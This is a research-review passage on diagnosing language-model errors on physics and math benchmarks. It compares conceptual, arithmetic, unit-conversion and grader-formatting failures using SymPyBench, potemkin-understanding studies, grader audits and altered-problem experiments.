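These results come from people, and the gap nearly disappears among the best students, so a strong language model may not show it. But some demands of the symbolic version apply to any solver.

The symbolic version also tests algebra. In the tortoise problem, a model can write both relations correctly, d = vt and d = ½at², and then make a mistake when eliminating t. A failure on MC-Symbolic can therefore be computational. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) reports that GPT-4o had trouble with symbolic manipulation as well as numerical calculation. If algebra causes a model to fail both versions, conditional accuracy will wrongly suggest a missing concept.

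The model must also match its result to an option that may be written in a different form. The options for the tortoise problem include 2v²/d and (2v)²/d, which look alike but differ by a factor of two.

Replacing numbers with letters can also remove information, such as a quantity's sign. In the fan problem, a model given only the letter α_brake may read it as the size of the deceleration and choose t = ω/α_brake, which is wrong according to the answer key. If the problem gave −87.3 rad/s² instead, the same model would probably get the right time. Misreadings like this could contribute to a pattern like 405B's, which often chose the right number after choosing the wrong formula.

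Current models differ in how well they keep track of assigned meanings. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) used 1,244 questions in which the prompt gave a familiar term a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. The questions weren't physics problems, but the results suggest that confusion about symbols is more likely to explain a weaker model's failures than a leading model's. An evaluator could avoid the letters by asking for an expression with the numbers substituted but not evaluated.

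### Do models derive the formula first?

The symbolic version would be a fairer test of one step if models normally wrote the complete formula before putting in the numbers. Dan, Cai and Wang (2025), in *Symbolic or Numerical?*, examined whether they do, using 193 textbook physics problems and four models from the DeepSeek family. People identified patterns in the solutions, and a language model then sorted the solutions by pattern.

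One of their examples is a 14 kg crate that a worker pushes 0.50 m with a force of 40 N while friction slows it from 0.60 to 0.20 m/s. The task is to find the thermal energy produced. A model that works symbolically first writes:

ΔE = Fd − ½m(v² − v₀²)

A model that works symbolically writes the complete formula, then substitutes the values and gets 22 J. A model that works numerically calculates the work done (20 J) and the change in kinetic energy (−2.2 J), then subtracts the second from the first. It gets the same answer but never writes the complete formula.

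When they answered correctly, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and a smaller Llama model trained to imitate it mostly derived the formula first. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, mostly substituted numbers step by step. MC-Symbolic therefore requires something close to a step of R1's usual method, but a formula that V3 might not otherwise write.

Dan and colleagues link symbolic derivation to accuracy, but one of their models doesn't fit this pattern. A Qwen model trained to imitate R1 substituted numbers early in 73.6% of its correct solutions, yet without worked examples it solved 72.4% of the problems, compared with 62.8% for the Llama model. They attribute its lead to superior symbolic processing, which is hard to reconcile with how often it substituted numbers early. The models also differ in other ways, so the study can't show whether deriving the formula first makes a model more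 accurate.

### Recognising a formula without using it

A model could answer the symbolic version correctly without understanding the concept, because many physics formulas are so common in textbooks that it could recall the right one without working out why it applies. The formula in the fan problem, α = ω/Δt, is the definition of average angular acceleration. *UGPhysics* (2025) found that models were better at recalling physics concepts than at mathematical derivation in a physics context. The jet problem is a better test of understanding than the fan problem because the familiar result, vt/2, gives the distance at full speed, not at half speed.

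In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) measured how often models can state a concept but fail to use it. They argue that an exam can test a person's understanding of a concept with only a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. They call a minimal set of questions a *keystone* if only a person who understands the concept could answer them all correctly. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the illusory façades of Potemkin villages, if it passes the keystone but still misunderstands the concept.

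*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They were then asked to judge whether an example fitted the concept, produce an example, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit. The potemkin rate, a measure of failure to apply concepts that a model has defined correctly, was 0.55 for judging examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them.

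The first figure is double the actual error rate, so that random guessing between yes and no would score 1. The models were therefore wrong about 28% of the time when judging examples. They were wrong about 40% of the time on each of the other tasks. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the doubling but mistakenly halves all three figures.

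A stronger objection in the post is that people can also memorise a definition without being able to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their tasks to people. They chose examples of mistakes that they thought no person who understood the concept would make, but these examples don't measure how often people fail. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with models on everyday reasoning. Both could complete a sentence about soup getting warmer, but did poorly when a small change to the situation meant the soup should get colder. People, like models, can therefore fail to carry an idea over to a similar case.

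The potemkin rate resembles conditional accuracy, but it counts failures after a success instead of successes after a failure. It also needs the same comparison with an overall rate. Because the models defined nearly every concept correctly, their overall failure rate on producing examples must have been roughly between 38% and 44%, however they did on the few concepts they couldn't define. The 40% shows that they often failed to use concepts they could define, but not whether being able to define a concept made any difference to how often they failed.

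Some failures may not have been conceptual. In game theory, for example, models had to produce payoff tables that met extra conditions, such as containing no repeated numbers. Gemini 2.0 failed all of these tasks, but the published rates don't separate misunderstandings of the concept from failures to meet the extra conditions.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models answer new questions and then grade their own answers. The models' grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time, which Mancoridis and colleagues consider a lower bound on misunderstanding because a model that understood the concept would have graded correctly. But this assumes that a model that understands the concept never makes mistakes, and the basic argument for conditional accuracy has the same weakness.

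The results of another of their tests are harder to explain by memorised definitions. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted its first answer about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. So this kind of inconsistency was already rare in some models in 2025.

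Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, interprets similar failures in the opposite way. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly explained how to compare decimals but then said that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Zhang concludes that the model had the knowledge but failed to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues would regard such a failure after a correct explanation as a sign that the model lacked the concept. They disagree partly about what it means to have a concept, so more test results alone would not settle the disagreement.

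A model may recognise a relation when it sees it but not think of it when solving a problem. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, used a = F/m in problems that needed relativity, but it might have picked the relativistic formula if it had been shown four options. An evaluator using conditional accuracy would then classify the failure as computational, even though the written solution contained a conceptual error.

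### When does a model have the concept?

In a narrow sense, a model has the concept for a given problem if it sets up the right relation. An evaluator can check this in a single solution, and that is enough to classify a particular error as conceptual or computational, regardless of how the model learned the relation.

A more demanding answer is that the model must apply the concept correctly across different cases, including ones where a familiar formula fails. For the jet, an evaluator could ask for the distance at a third of the final speed, which is vt/18, or make the acceleration uneven so that none of these formulas holds. Changing only the numbers is a weaker test, because the same memorised formula still works. SymPyBench's variants of a problem change the numbers and the wording but not the situation, so success across them is only limited evidence of understanding in this sense.

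Even a right answer in a new case may rest on the wrong idea. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) asked people and models for the rules behind their answers to visual puzzles, and separated the correct rules that used the intended concept from those that did not. Some researchers would ask for more than good answers and explanations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts accounts that judge understanding by what a model can do with accounts that also require suitable internal representations. Conditional accuracy records only answers, so it can't show whether a model has those representations.

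The two answers can lead to different diagnoses of the same model. Suppose a model sets up the right relation in nine of ten varied problems and the wrong one in the tenth. The tenth solution contains a conceptual error under the narrow answer, but under the demanding one, the model may well have the concept and have failed to apply it once. Imani and colleagues conclude that Maverick and Scout mostly understand the physics in the demanding sense, and choosing the right formula for one situation at a time is not enough to support that conclusion.

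## How can arithmetic, unit and formatting failures be separated from one another?

Even if a model set up the right relation, a developer still needs to know what went wrong afterwards. Training on arithmetic won't help a model that fails to convert centimetres to metres, and no training is needed if the grader rejected a correct answer.

The three SymPyBench formats can't separate arithmetic, unit and formatting failures. MC-Symbolic removes the arithmetic, the units and the written answer together, so conditional accuracy is the same whichever of them caused a free-form failure. MC-Numerical doesn't help much, because it still requires both the arithmetic and the unit conversion, and a model can make a mistake in either and still choose the correct option.

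An evaluator can separate these failures better by comparing two versions of a question that differ in only one demand, such as arithmetic, units or formatting. Several research groups have tried this, but the versions in each pair also differed in some other way.

| Failed version | Comparison version | Demand removed | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as a number | Answer as an unevaluated expression | Arithmetic | The model must write the whole relation in one piece |
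| Mixed units | Units already converted | Unit conversion | The numbers, e.g. 3.3 instead of 330 |
| Answer in prose | Program that a computer runs | Arithmetic | The model must write code, and may choose another method |
| Strict grading | Lenient grading of the same response | Exact notation | The grader may accept wrong answers |

### The relation and the arithmetic

In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used four versions of school word problems to test the relation between quantities and the arithmetic separately. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes.

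| Version | What the model sees | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The problem with numbers | 10 |
| Numerical expression | The same problem, with an instruction to give an expression | 12 × (50/60) |
| Symbolic expression | The problem with $x an hour and y minutes | x × (y/60) |
| Bare arithmetic | "What is the value of 12 × (50/60)?" | 10 |

The original question requires both finding the relation and doing the calculation. The two expression versions require only the first, and the bare arithmetic version requires only the second. No version has answer options, so lucky guesses are rare. The numerical expression also avoids the letters that confused many physics students.

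This design does not isolate unit conversion, because the conversion from minutes to hours is part of the expression. A model that writes 12 × 50 fails both expression versions and seems to have the wrong relation, although its only error may be the missing conversion.

Cheng and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion. These models are small and older, so the results are useful mainly for demonstrating the method. The problems came from GSM8K, where each takes two to eight steps, and SVAMP, where each takes one step but may include irrelevant numbers.

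When the models had to answer GSM8K problems without writing any working, they made fewer errors on both expression versions than on bare arithmetic. They still often failed to find the relation. Llama 3 8B wrote the right symbolic expression for 45.7% of the problems, and Qwen2.5 32B for 76.8%.

Cheng and colleagues then let the models reason step by step, or use chain of thought (the "CoT" of the title). The table shows how many percentage points each model gained.

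| Version | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Bare arithmetic | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Numerical expression | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Symbolic expression | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Step-by-step reasoning helps about as much on the original problems as on bare arithmetic, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that it mainly helps with calculation. This is plausible, because a model that must answer at once has to evaluate a long expression without writing down intermediate results. They add that some of the gain on the original problems may come from models having seen them in training.

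On SVAMP, even the smallest models did well on bare arithmetic, often better than on the expressions. Whether the arithmetic or the relation causes more failures therefore depends on both the model and the length of the calculation.

The GSM8K results also suggest that the symbolic version adds a difficulty of its own. Llama 3 8B gained 64.8 points on the original problems with step-by-step reasoning, so it must have solved at least 64.8% of them that way. It wrote the right symbolic expression for only 56.7% under the same conditions, so it found the right number but not the right formula on at least 8% of the problems. Grading errors could explain part of this difference, since GPT-4o-mini judged the formulas and disagreed with people on 6% of a sample of 120. But in both of the grading errors that Cheng and colleagues print, it accepted a wrong formula, and errors of that kind would make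 the true difference larger.

These are overall accuracies. To diagnose a particular failure, an evaluator needs the model's results on every version of that problem. If the model fails the original and the bare arithmetic but writes the right expression, the arithmetic is the likely cause. If it gets the arithmetic right but the expression wrong, the relation is the likely cause. If it gets both right, either it has trouble combining them or the original failure was a chance slip, and asking the original again would help to show which.

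This reasoning assumes that a model solving the original problem also finds the relation before calculating. Cheng and colleagues looked for these two stages inside Llama 3 8B, using simple addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems. The operation became detectable around layers 13 and 14, and the calculation began around layer 18. When they copied the internal state from a problem whose answer was x − y into the model's processing of a problem that required 5 + 3, its output shifted towards 2, the answer to 5 − 3. This supports the division into two stages, but only for one-step problems that the model answers without writing out its working.

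### Unit conversion

An evaluator can test unit handling by stating the same quantities in the unit the answer needs and in a smaller one. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) did this with 1,000 simple problems. In one, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the question asks for their total length in metres. Mistral Small 4 correctly calculated 11 × 330 = 3630 centimetres, but answered 3630 metres instead of 36.3. This is a computational error because the model used the right relation and only left out the conversion.

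Mistral solved 98.0% of the problems when the units were already converted and 69.9% when they were not. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell only from 99.7% to 97.1%, and three versions of Qwen3.5 did not get worse.

Atta-Duncan also reports paired results, which let us calculate a conditional accuracy. Mistral failed 301 problems with unconverted units and solved 288 of these (95.7%) with converted units. That percentage is weak evidence on its own, because Mistral failed only 20 problems with converted units, so its conditional accuracy had to be at least 93.4%. The stronger evidence is that Mistral solved 288 problems only with converted units and 7 only with unconverted ones, because random variation between attempts would have made these two counts similar.

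Accuracy also depended on the type of problem. With unconverted units, Mistral was right on 98.0% of problems that added two volumes, but on only 44.3% of those that multiplied a length, like the one about the boards. Its reasoning mode was off and it usually answered in about a dozen tokens (words or parts of words), so it might have done better if it had written out more steps.

A unit error may not come from a failed conversion. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The models made more errors when the two quantities were close. The difference between the numbers and the difference between the units predicted the models' choices, which suggests that the models relied at least partly on rough cues instead of exact conversion. Extra practice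 with conversion factors might not help such a model.

Models may also fail to correct unit errors in their own working. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted mistakes into step-by-step reasoning and measured the effect on the final answer. Unit-conversion mistakes lowered accuracy by about 9% on average. Models often stopped to check arithmetic mistakes but tended to carry unit mistakes through to the end. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were largely unaffected. The 9% figure is uncertain because many questions did not specify a unit for the answer.

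Unit error rates also vary by subject. In *CMPhysBench* (2025), a benchmark on the physics of solids and liquids, GPT-4o labelled under 2% of models' errors as unit errors, and typically 20–30% as mathematical or logical. An evaluator can't assume that Mistral's rate, or any other published rate, applies to a new set of problems.

### Prose and code

Letting the model write a program removes only the arithmetic from its task. Ran and colleagues compared programs with prose answers on AtmosCoder-Bench, and neither version offered answer options.

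| Model | Program | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, reasoning | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.8% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.4% | 80.3% |
| ClimateGPT-70B | 3.1% | 4.1% |

The capable models score nearly the same in prose and with programs, with programs ahead by at most 3.0 points. Programs should have done much better if arithmetic slips had caused most of the failures in prose, so most of these models' failures probably have other causes. ClimateGPT, a weaker model adapted to climate science, did slightly worse with programs, partly because it writes poor code.

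A small gap in accuracy can still be a large share of a strong model's failures. GPT-5.5 with reasoning failed 4.4% of the time in prose and 2.4% with programs, a drop of nearly half. About half a point of that two-point gap is due to running out of space rather than to arithmetic, because 7 of the model's 1,308 prose attempts were cut off before reaching an answer.

Code can also correct errors that have nothing to do with arithmetic. In one problem, moisture flows from damper to drier air, and the formula for the flow has a minus sign. Four of six model configurations dropped the sign in all three prose answers, although they got the size of the flow right. Across all six, 6 of 18 prose answers and 14 of 18 programs kept the minus sign.

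Another problem involves an equation that can only be solved by repeated approximation. In its prose answer, GPT-5.5 wrote the correct formula but stopped after one substitution, giving a particle diameter of 178.7 nanometres instead of 151.6. A program can repeat the substitution until the result stops changing.

A model sometimes uses a different formula in code than in prose. One question asks how high moist air must rise before fog forms. In prose, GPT-5.5 divided the gap between the temperature and the dew point by the rate at which rising air cools, and got about 0.61 km. This is a conceptual error, because the dew point also falls as the air rises, so the gap closes more slowly. In code, the model solved directly for the height at which the air becomes saturated and got the right answer, 0.763 km, in all three attempts. Comparing the two formulas would reveal the conceptual error,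 which an evaluator who saw only the scores would have mistaken for an arithmetic one.

A model that answers in code still has to write the unit conversions into the program. Ran and colleagues found that long calculations with many different units were among the hardest problems even in this format. A model that fails in both prose and code may therefore have made a unit error, which the evaluator can check by giving it the same problem with the units already converted.

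### Grading the same response twice

An evaluator can look for formatting failures by regrading each rejected response with a more lenient grader. Since the response is the same, any change in the result must come from the grading.

Atta-Duncan separated Mistral's formatting failures from its real errors by regrading its answers. When the problems contained numbers in scientific notation, the original grader accepted only 0.5% of Mistral's answers. The prompt had asked for a number, but the grader did not recognise forms such as "1.494 x 10^4". After Atta-Duncan rewrote such numbers in a notation the grader could read, the score rose to 99.6%. The same regrading left Mistral's score on problems with unconverted units at 69.9%. Almost all the failures on scientific notation were therefore formatting failures, while those on unconverted units were real errors.

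Many rule-based graders reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors made by automatic graders. Rule-based graders almost never accepted a wrong mathematical answer, but on average they accepted only 86–93% of the right ones. On general science questions, they accepted 35–58% of the right answers. Even trivial differences can cause a rejection, as in an example from *TinyV* (2025) where a model wrote "f(x)=2x" and the answer key had the same formula with extra spaces. Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which were correct.

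Grading is similarly unreliable in physics. Ansari and colleagues found that grader errors caused 40 of 56 rejections in PHYBench and 48 of 74 in PRISM-Physics, both of which use rule-based grading. Grader errors caused only 3 of 22 rejections in UGPhysics, where a language model helps with the grading. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based grader accepted 22.2% of the answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. Replacing it with a language model helped particularly in physics and engineering, where answers take many forms.

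When a grader rejects right answers because of their format, these rejections make up a larger share of the apparent failures of a better model. Suppose a grader accepts half of all right answers and no wrong ones. If a model gets 40 of 100 problems right, the grader rejects 20 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so 25% of the apparent failures are formatting failures. If the model gets 90 right, the grader rejects 45 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and the share is 82%.

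Lenient graders make the opposite mistake. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a language model used as a grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If an evaluator used it to regrade 100 rejected responses, 20 of which were right, it would accept about 17 of the right ones and 27 of the wrong ones. Formatting would then seem to explain 44 of the failures instead of 20. Some graders do much better. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that one based on Gemini 2.5 Pro graded short answers to olympiad problems almost as well as people did.

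Where possible, it is safer to rewrite the notation and then compare the values exactly, as Atta-Duncan did, because this is very unlikely to mark a wrong number as correct. Widening the numerical tolerance is a poor substitute because it would also accept answers with small arithmetic errors.

The lenient grader should also read the unit. If the question about the boards asked for metres, "3630 centimetres" is the right length in the wrong unit, which is at most a formatting failure, while "3630 metres" is a hundred times too long. A grader that compares only the numbers would reject both answers without distinguishing between these errors.

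### What the size of an error can reveal

The size of the discrepancy sometimes indicates the kind of error. In the electric-field problem from Imani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B answered 587.5 N/C, which was too small by a factor of about 995. The model therefore seems to have made a power-of-ten error, which would account for a factor of 1,000, and another error of about 0.5%.

Rounding could explain the small error. The formula is E = kq/r², where kq is 18.789 and r² is 0.00003215 in the problem's units. Rounding these to 18.8 and 0.000032 gives 587,500, which has the same digits as the model's answer. If the model also misplaced the decimal point and used 0.032 for r², it would get exactly 587.5.

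But the same number could come from a unit error. The model might have found 587.5 kilonewtons per coulomb (587,500 N/C) and then left out "kilo". We can't tell this from a misplaced decimal point by the size of the error, a factor of 1,000. That factor does make an unconverted distance unlikely. The formula squares the distance, so using centimetres or millimetres instead of metres would change the result by a factor of 10,000 or a million.

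A ratio so close to a power of ten is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the ratio of the right answer to the wrong one were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, it would be this close only about once in 220 cases. The evidence is weaker if the evaluator tries many explanations. With 20 factors, such as 60 for minutes and 3.6 for kilometres per hour, each combined with any power of ten, the chance of at least one match this close rises to about 9%.

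Patterns across many problems are more convincing. Of Mistral's 301 errors with unconverted units, 265 were wrong by an exact power of ten. Atta-Duncan notes that this is consistent with the model carrying over the number of smaller units without converting it, but cautions that the outputs do not show what happened inside the model.

Round input values can make a conceptual error look like a misplaced decimal point. An object's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. If the speed is 10 m/s and a model doesn't square it, the answer is too small by a factor of ten.

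An evaluator can check for this by changing the values, which SymPyBench's programs make easy. At 7 m/s, the same mistake would make the answer too small by a factor of seven. A missing conversion from centimetres to metres would give the same factor at every speed, and a random slip would probably disappear or change size. A constant factor still doesn't prove a unit error, because always leaving out the ½, which is a conceptual error, also gives a constant factor of two.

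## Does reading the model's working lead to the same diagnosis?

Conditional accuracy lets researchers infer the cause of an error from a pattern of right and wrong answers. Reading the solution to find the step that fails uses different evidence, so researchers can use each method to check the other.

### How coders label a solution

A coder, either a person or another language model, usually splits a solution into steps and labels each one from a fixed list. Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, used four labels. A step is a procedural error if it contains a slip in copying, arithmetic or algebra, and a conceptual error if it misapplies a principle or misrepresents the problem. It is an impasse if the model cannot go on. Any other step is "conditionally correct", meaning right given what came before it.

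Other studies label the whole response. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), a test on quantum field theory, uses a model judge instructed to consider only the step on which the final answer depends. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) have GPT-4o translate the reasoning of a wrong solution into a Python program, and then they run it. If the program gives the right answer, the solution went wrong only in calculating or copying numbers; otherwise, they label the error "logical".

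This is close to the definition of a conceptual error used so far, because it tests whether the answer would have been correct with flawless calculation. The main difference is unit conversion. If a model omits a conversion, the program omits it too, and the error counts as logical. The rubric in *PhysMaster* (2025), a project on AI for physics research, instead groups unit-conversion errors with algebra and arithmetic errors.

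A translator might also repair a flawed argument. Shrestha and colleagues noticed GPT-4o doing this when it was given the problem, so they gave it only the problem's numbers. They then checked 200 classifications by hand and found 197 correct.

### The mix of errors depends on the problems

Zhang and Graf tested four models on three kinds of problems, with ten problems of each kind and three attempts at each problem. GPT-4o correctly multiplied two five-digit numbers in 2 of 30 attempts, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did so in all 30. On equations such as 2x³ = 3y², which the models had to solve in positive whole numbers, GPT-4o was right 8 times and o1 25 times. Procedural errors were the most common overall, and conceptual errors appeared mainly in the whole-number equations. Multiplication leaves little room for conceptual errors, so a test with many multiplication problems will make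 almost any model's errors look computational.

The thermodynamics problems in Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025), *Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems*, show the same dependence. Experts marked five models' answers like an exam, giving half a point for each correct step, and assigned every lost half-point to one of six error types. Thirteen simple problems each involved a single change in a gas, and nine advanced ones had several parts. The table gives the share of lost marks for two of the models.

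| Type of error | GPT-4o, simple | Le Chat, simple | GPT-4o, advanced | Le Chat, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 53% | 17% | 27% | 39% |
| Wrong equations | 13% | 16% | 10% | 18% |
| Losing track of the context | 0% | 9% | 59% | 31% |
| Numerical errors | 20% | 53% | under 1% | 11% |
| Other | 15% | 5% | 3% | under 1% |

On the simple problems, more than half of the marks that Mistral's Le Chat lost were for numerical errors. On the advanced ones, it lost far more marks to misread situations and wrong assumptions. GPT-4o could run Python and Le Chat could not, which probably explains much of the difference in their numerical errors. The shares measure lost marks, not separate mistakes, and one early mistake can lose several half-points.

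Shrestha and colleagues changed only the size of the numbers in 100 school word problems, making 50 variants of each at six levels. At level 1, every new number has as many digits as the original. At level 6, the new numbers lie between one and ten million, except for some kept small to limit the size of the answer. The table gives errors as a percentage of all responses.

| Model | Logical, level 1 | Other, level 1 | Logical, level 6 | Other, level 6 | Logical share of errors, level 1 → 6 |
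|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3 | 3.6 | 38.5 | 37.2 | 87% → 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5 | 1.9 | 19.4 | 68.8 | 88% → 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 16.4 | 93% → 38% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 98% → 50% |

The same Llama model on the same problems would seem to have mostly conceptual trouble at level 1 and mostly computational trouble at level 6. A conceptual share, whichever method produces it, therefore describes a model on a particular set of problems. These models are old and mostly small. The reasoning model o3-mini made 4 to 6 logical errors per 100 problems at every level and almost no errors of other kinds.

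The rise in logical errors is a more serious problem for conditional accuracy. The right relation is the same at every level, yet Gemma set up a wrong one 14 percentage points more often when the numbers were large. An MC-Symbolic question removes the numbers, so it may also remove conceptual errors that the numbers caused. A model could then choose the right formula even though it used the wrong one in its failed numerical solution.

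Most of these logical errors were intermittent rather than permanent gaps in knowledge. When Gemma answered each of 100 problems once, it used the right logic on 74 at level 1 and 59 at level 6. With 48 attempts per problem, it used the right logic at least once on 92 at level 1 and 94 at level 6. Although one success in 48 attempts is an easy standard to meet, the gap between the levels disappeared.

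### Misreadings that look like missing concepts

*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) separates physics errors from misread questions. The test has 21 multiple-choice questions about moving reference frames, many with hand-drawn pictures. The models could not have memorised it because it was not public at the time. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash answered each question 30 times, for 1,890 responses in total. For each response, coders recorded whether the model described the picture correctly, whether it applied the right physics, and whether its choice followed from its reasoning.

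Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 88.6% and GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, 73.3%. First-year physics students averaged 61.5%. Every wrong answer from Flash came from misreading a picture.

One question shows a drone flying straight across a river while Alice passes on a boat, and asks whether the drone moves faster relative to Alice than relative to the bank. It does, because the two motions are at right angles. GPT-5.2 got this wrong in all 30 attempts, but the coders judged its physics correct every time. The model had described the drone's path as running partly along the river, then reasoned correctly from that description. Without the working, such a consistent failure would look like a missing concept.

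Under the definitions used so far, this is still a conceptual error, because the model set up the wrong relation for the situation. But more training on relative velocity would probably not correct it. The labels were some guide to what would help. With reasoning switched on at a medium setting, GPT-5.2's score rose from 60% to 100% on one question where its errors were in the physics, and from 43% to 97% on another. Its score on the drone question stayed near zero. One exception was a question about liquid in a sliding container, where most of its errors were visual but its score rose from 7% to 90% at the high setting.

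SymPyBench has no pictures, but models can also misread words. One question in the English translation used "comoving", a term with a special meaning in relativity, and GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer 97% of the time. After Tufino and colleagues changed the word to "attached", the model was wrong 20% of the time. If all three SymPyBench formats shared such a word, a model could fail all of them because of the wording, even if it could do the physics.

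Reading the working also reveals right answers that rest on a mistake. On the liquid question, Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of 30 responses but always chose the right option, because the mistake affected only one of the wrong options.

### How newer models fail

Ran and colleagues analysed failures on AtmosCoder-Bench, their atmospheric science benchmark, where each model's program shows which formula it used. They tested 16 configurations, mostly models run both with and without reasoning. Accuracy ranged from 41.1% for Qwen2.5 72B to 97.6% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning.

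They found that some of the hardest problems were long chains of calculation with mixed units. In one, the model has to calculate how far the air in a rising cloud exceeds saturation by combining droplet radii in micrometres, water content in grams per cubic metre and pressure in kilopascals. Only 4 of the 16 configurations solved it in most of their runs. The 36 wrong answers spanned more than 40 orders of magnitude, and no non-zero value appeared twice, so the models did not share a single misconception.

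In other problems, models stated a constraint but did not keep to it. In one, the task is to find the updraft speed in a cyclone, where air flows in through the side of an imaginary cylinder and leaves through the top. Inflow and outflow must balance, so the speed is 2uΔz/R, or 0.012 m/s, where u is the inflow speed, Δz the depth of the layer and R the radius. Eleven configurations gave 0.006 m/s in at least some runs because they stated the balance but left out the factor of two that comes from the area of the side.

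Models also recalled specialised formulas incorrectly, used them outside their valid range, or mixed up related quantities. In one problem, particles below a certain size make up 2.3% of the total weight but 65.0% of the total number, and the model has to convert between the weight and number distributions.

Ran and colleagues conclude that many failures come from applying known rules inconsistently, not from missing knowledge. One of their experiments supports this for strong models but less so for weak ones. They removed the formulas or constants supplied in the textbook wording of 169 problems. Accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 96.1% for GPT-5.5 without reasoning, but from 87.6% to 69.0% for the small Qwen3.5 9B. The missing formulas and constants therefore account for about 60% of the small model's failures on the stripped versions.

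### When the familiar method no longer applies

To see whether models adapt a method or merely repeat it, Ran and colleagues changed one detail in each of 67 problems so that the usual solution gave a wrong answer. They calculated that wrong answer in advance, so if a model returned it, they could identify the error from the number alone.

For example, one original problem mentions an "east wind", which blows from the east. The altered version has an "eastward wind", which blows towards the east, so the resulting temperature change has the opposite sign. In 8 of 27 runs, models gave the right size for the change but the sign from the original problem.

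In a harder case, the task is to find how fast two balls must roll towards each other on a frictionless surface for the Earth's rotation to make them just miss. The usual solution assumes that they curve only slightly and pass at the midpoint. This assumption fails in the altered version, where the balls are 4 cm wide and start with their centres 8 cm apart. Seven of nine configurations gave the predicted wrong answer at least once, and it appeared in 18 of 27 runs overall.

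GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning failed 3% of the altered problems whose originals they had solved, while Qwen3.5 9B without reasoning failed 36%. Reasoning cut the rate for DeepSeek-V4-flash from 21% to 6%. Some of the larger rates may reflect instability, because a model that solved the original once could fail it on another attempt. The predicted wrong answers are better evidence, since a random slip would rarely produce them. The low rates for the strongest models may be too favourable, because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 alterations and the researchers accepted each one only after a leading model had solved it.

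Imani and colleagues found a similar failure in Qwen2.5-72B, which used Newtonian formulas in its answers to relativity problems. For a force along the direction of motion, relativity gives a = F/(γ³m), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), v is the speed and c is the speed of light. At 80% of the speed of light, γ³ is about 4.6, so a = F/m overstates the acceleration by that factor. At 10%, the result is only 1.5% too large, and a grader with a 5% tolerance would accept it, but someone reading the working would notice the wrong formula at either speed.

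### Knowing a rule but not applying it

In *CMPhysBench*, the error-analysis prompt's example of a conceptual error is using Newtonian mechanics at relativistic speeds. That label is correct for the solution, but it doesn't show whether the model lacked the relativistic formula or failed to identify that the problem required it.

Sometimes the working shows that the model had the necessary knowledge. In one altered problem, GPT-5.5 was given the average heat flux through a layer of air, but the formula required the surface flux, which was twice as large. The model wrote in a comment that the number was a layer average, then used it as the surface value. In the thermodynamics study, Llama 3.1 described a process as "adiabatic and irreversible but we can use an isentropic relation", although that relation is valid only for a reversible process. Loubet and colleagues found that all five models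 assumed reversibility in every attempt at one of the simple problems, although the problem text did not state it.

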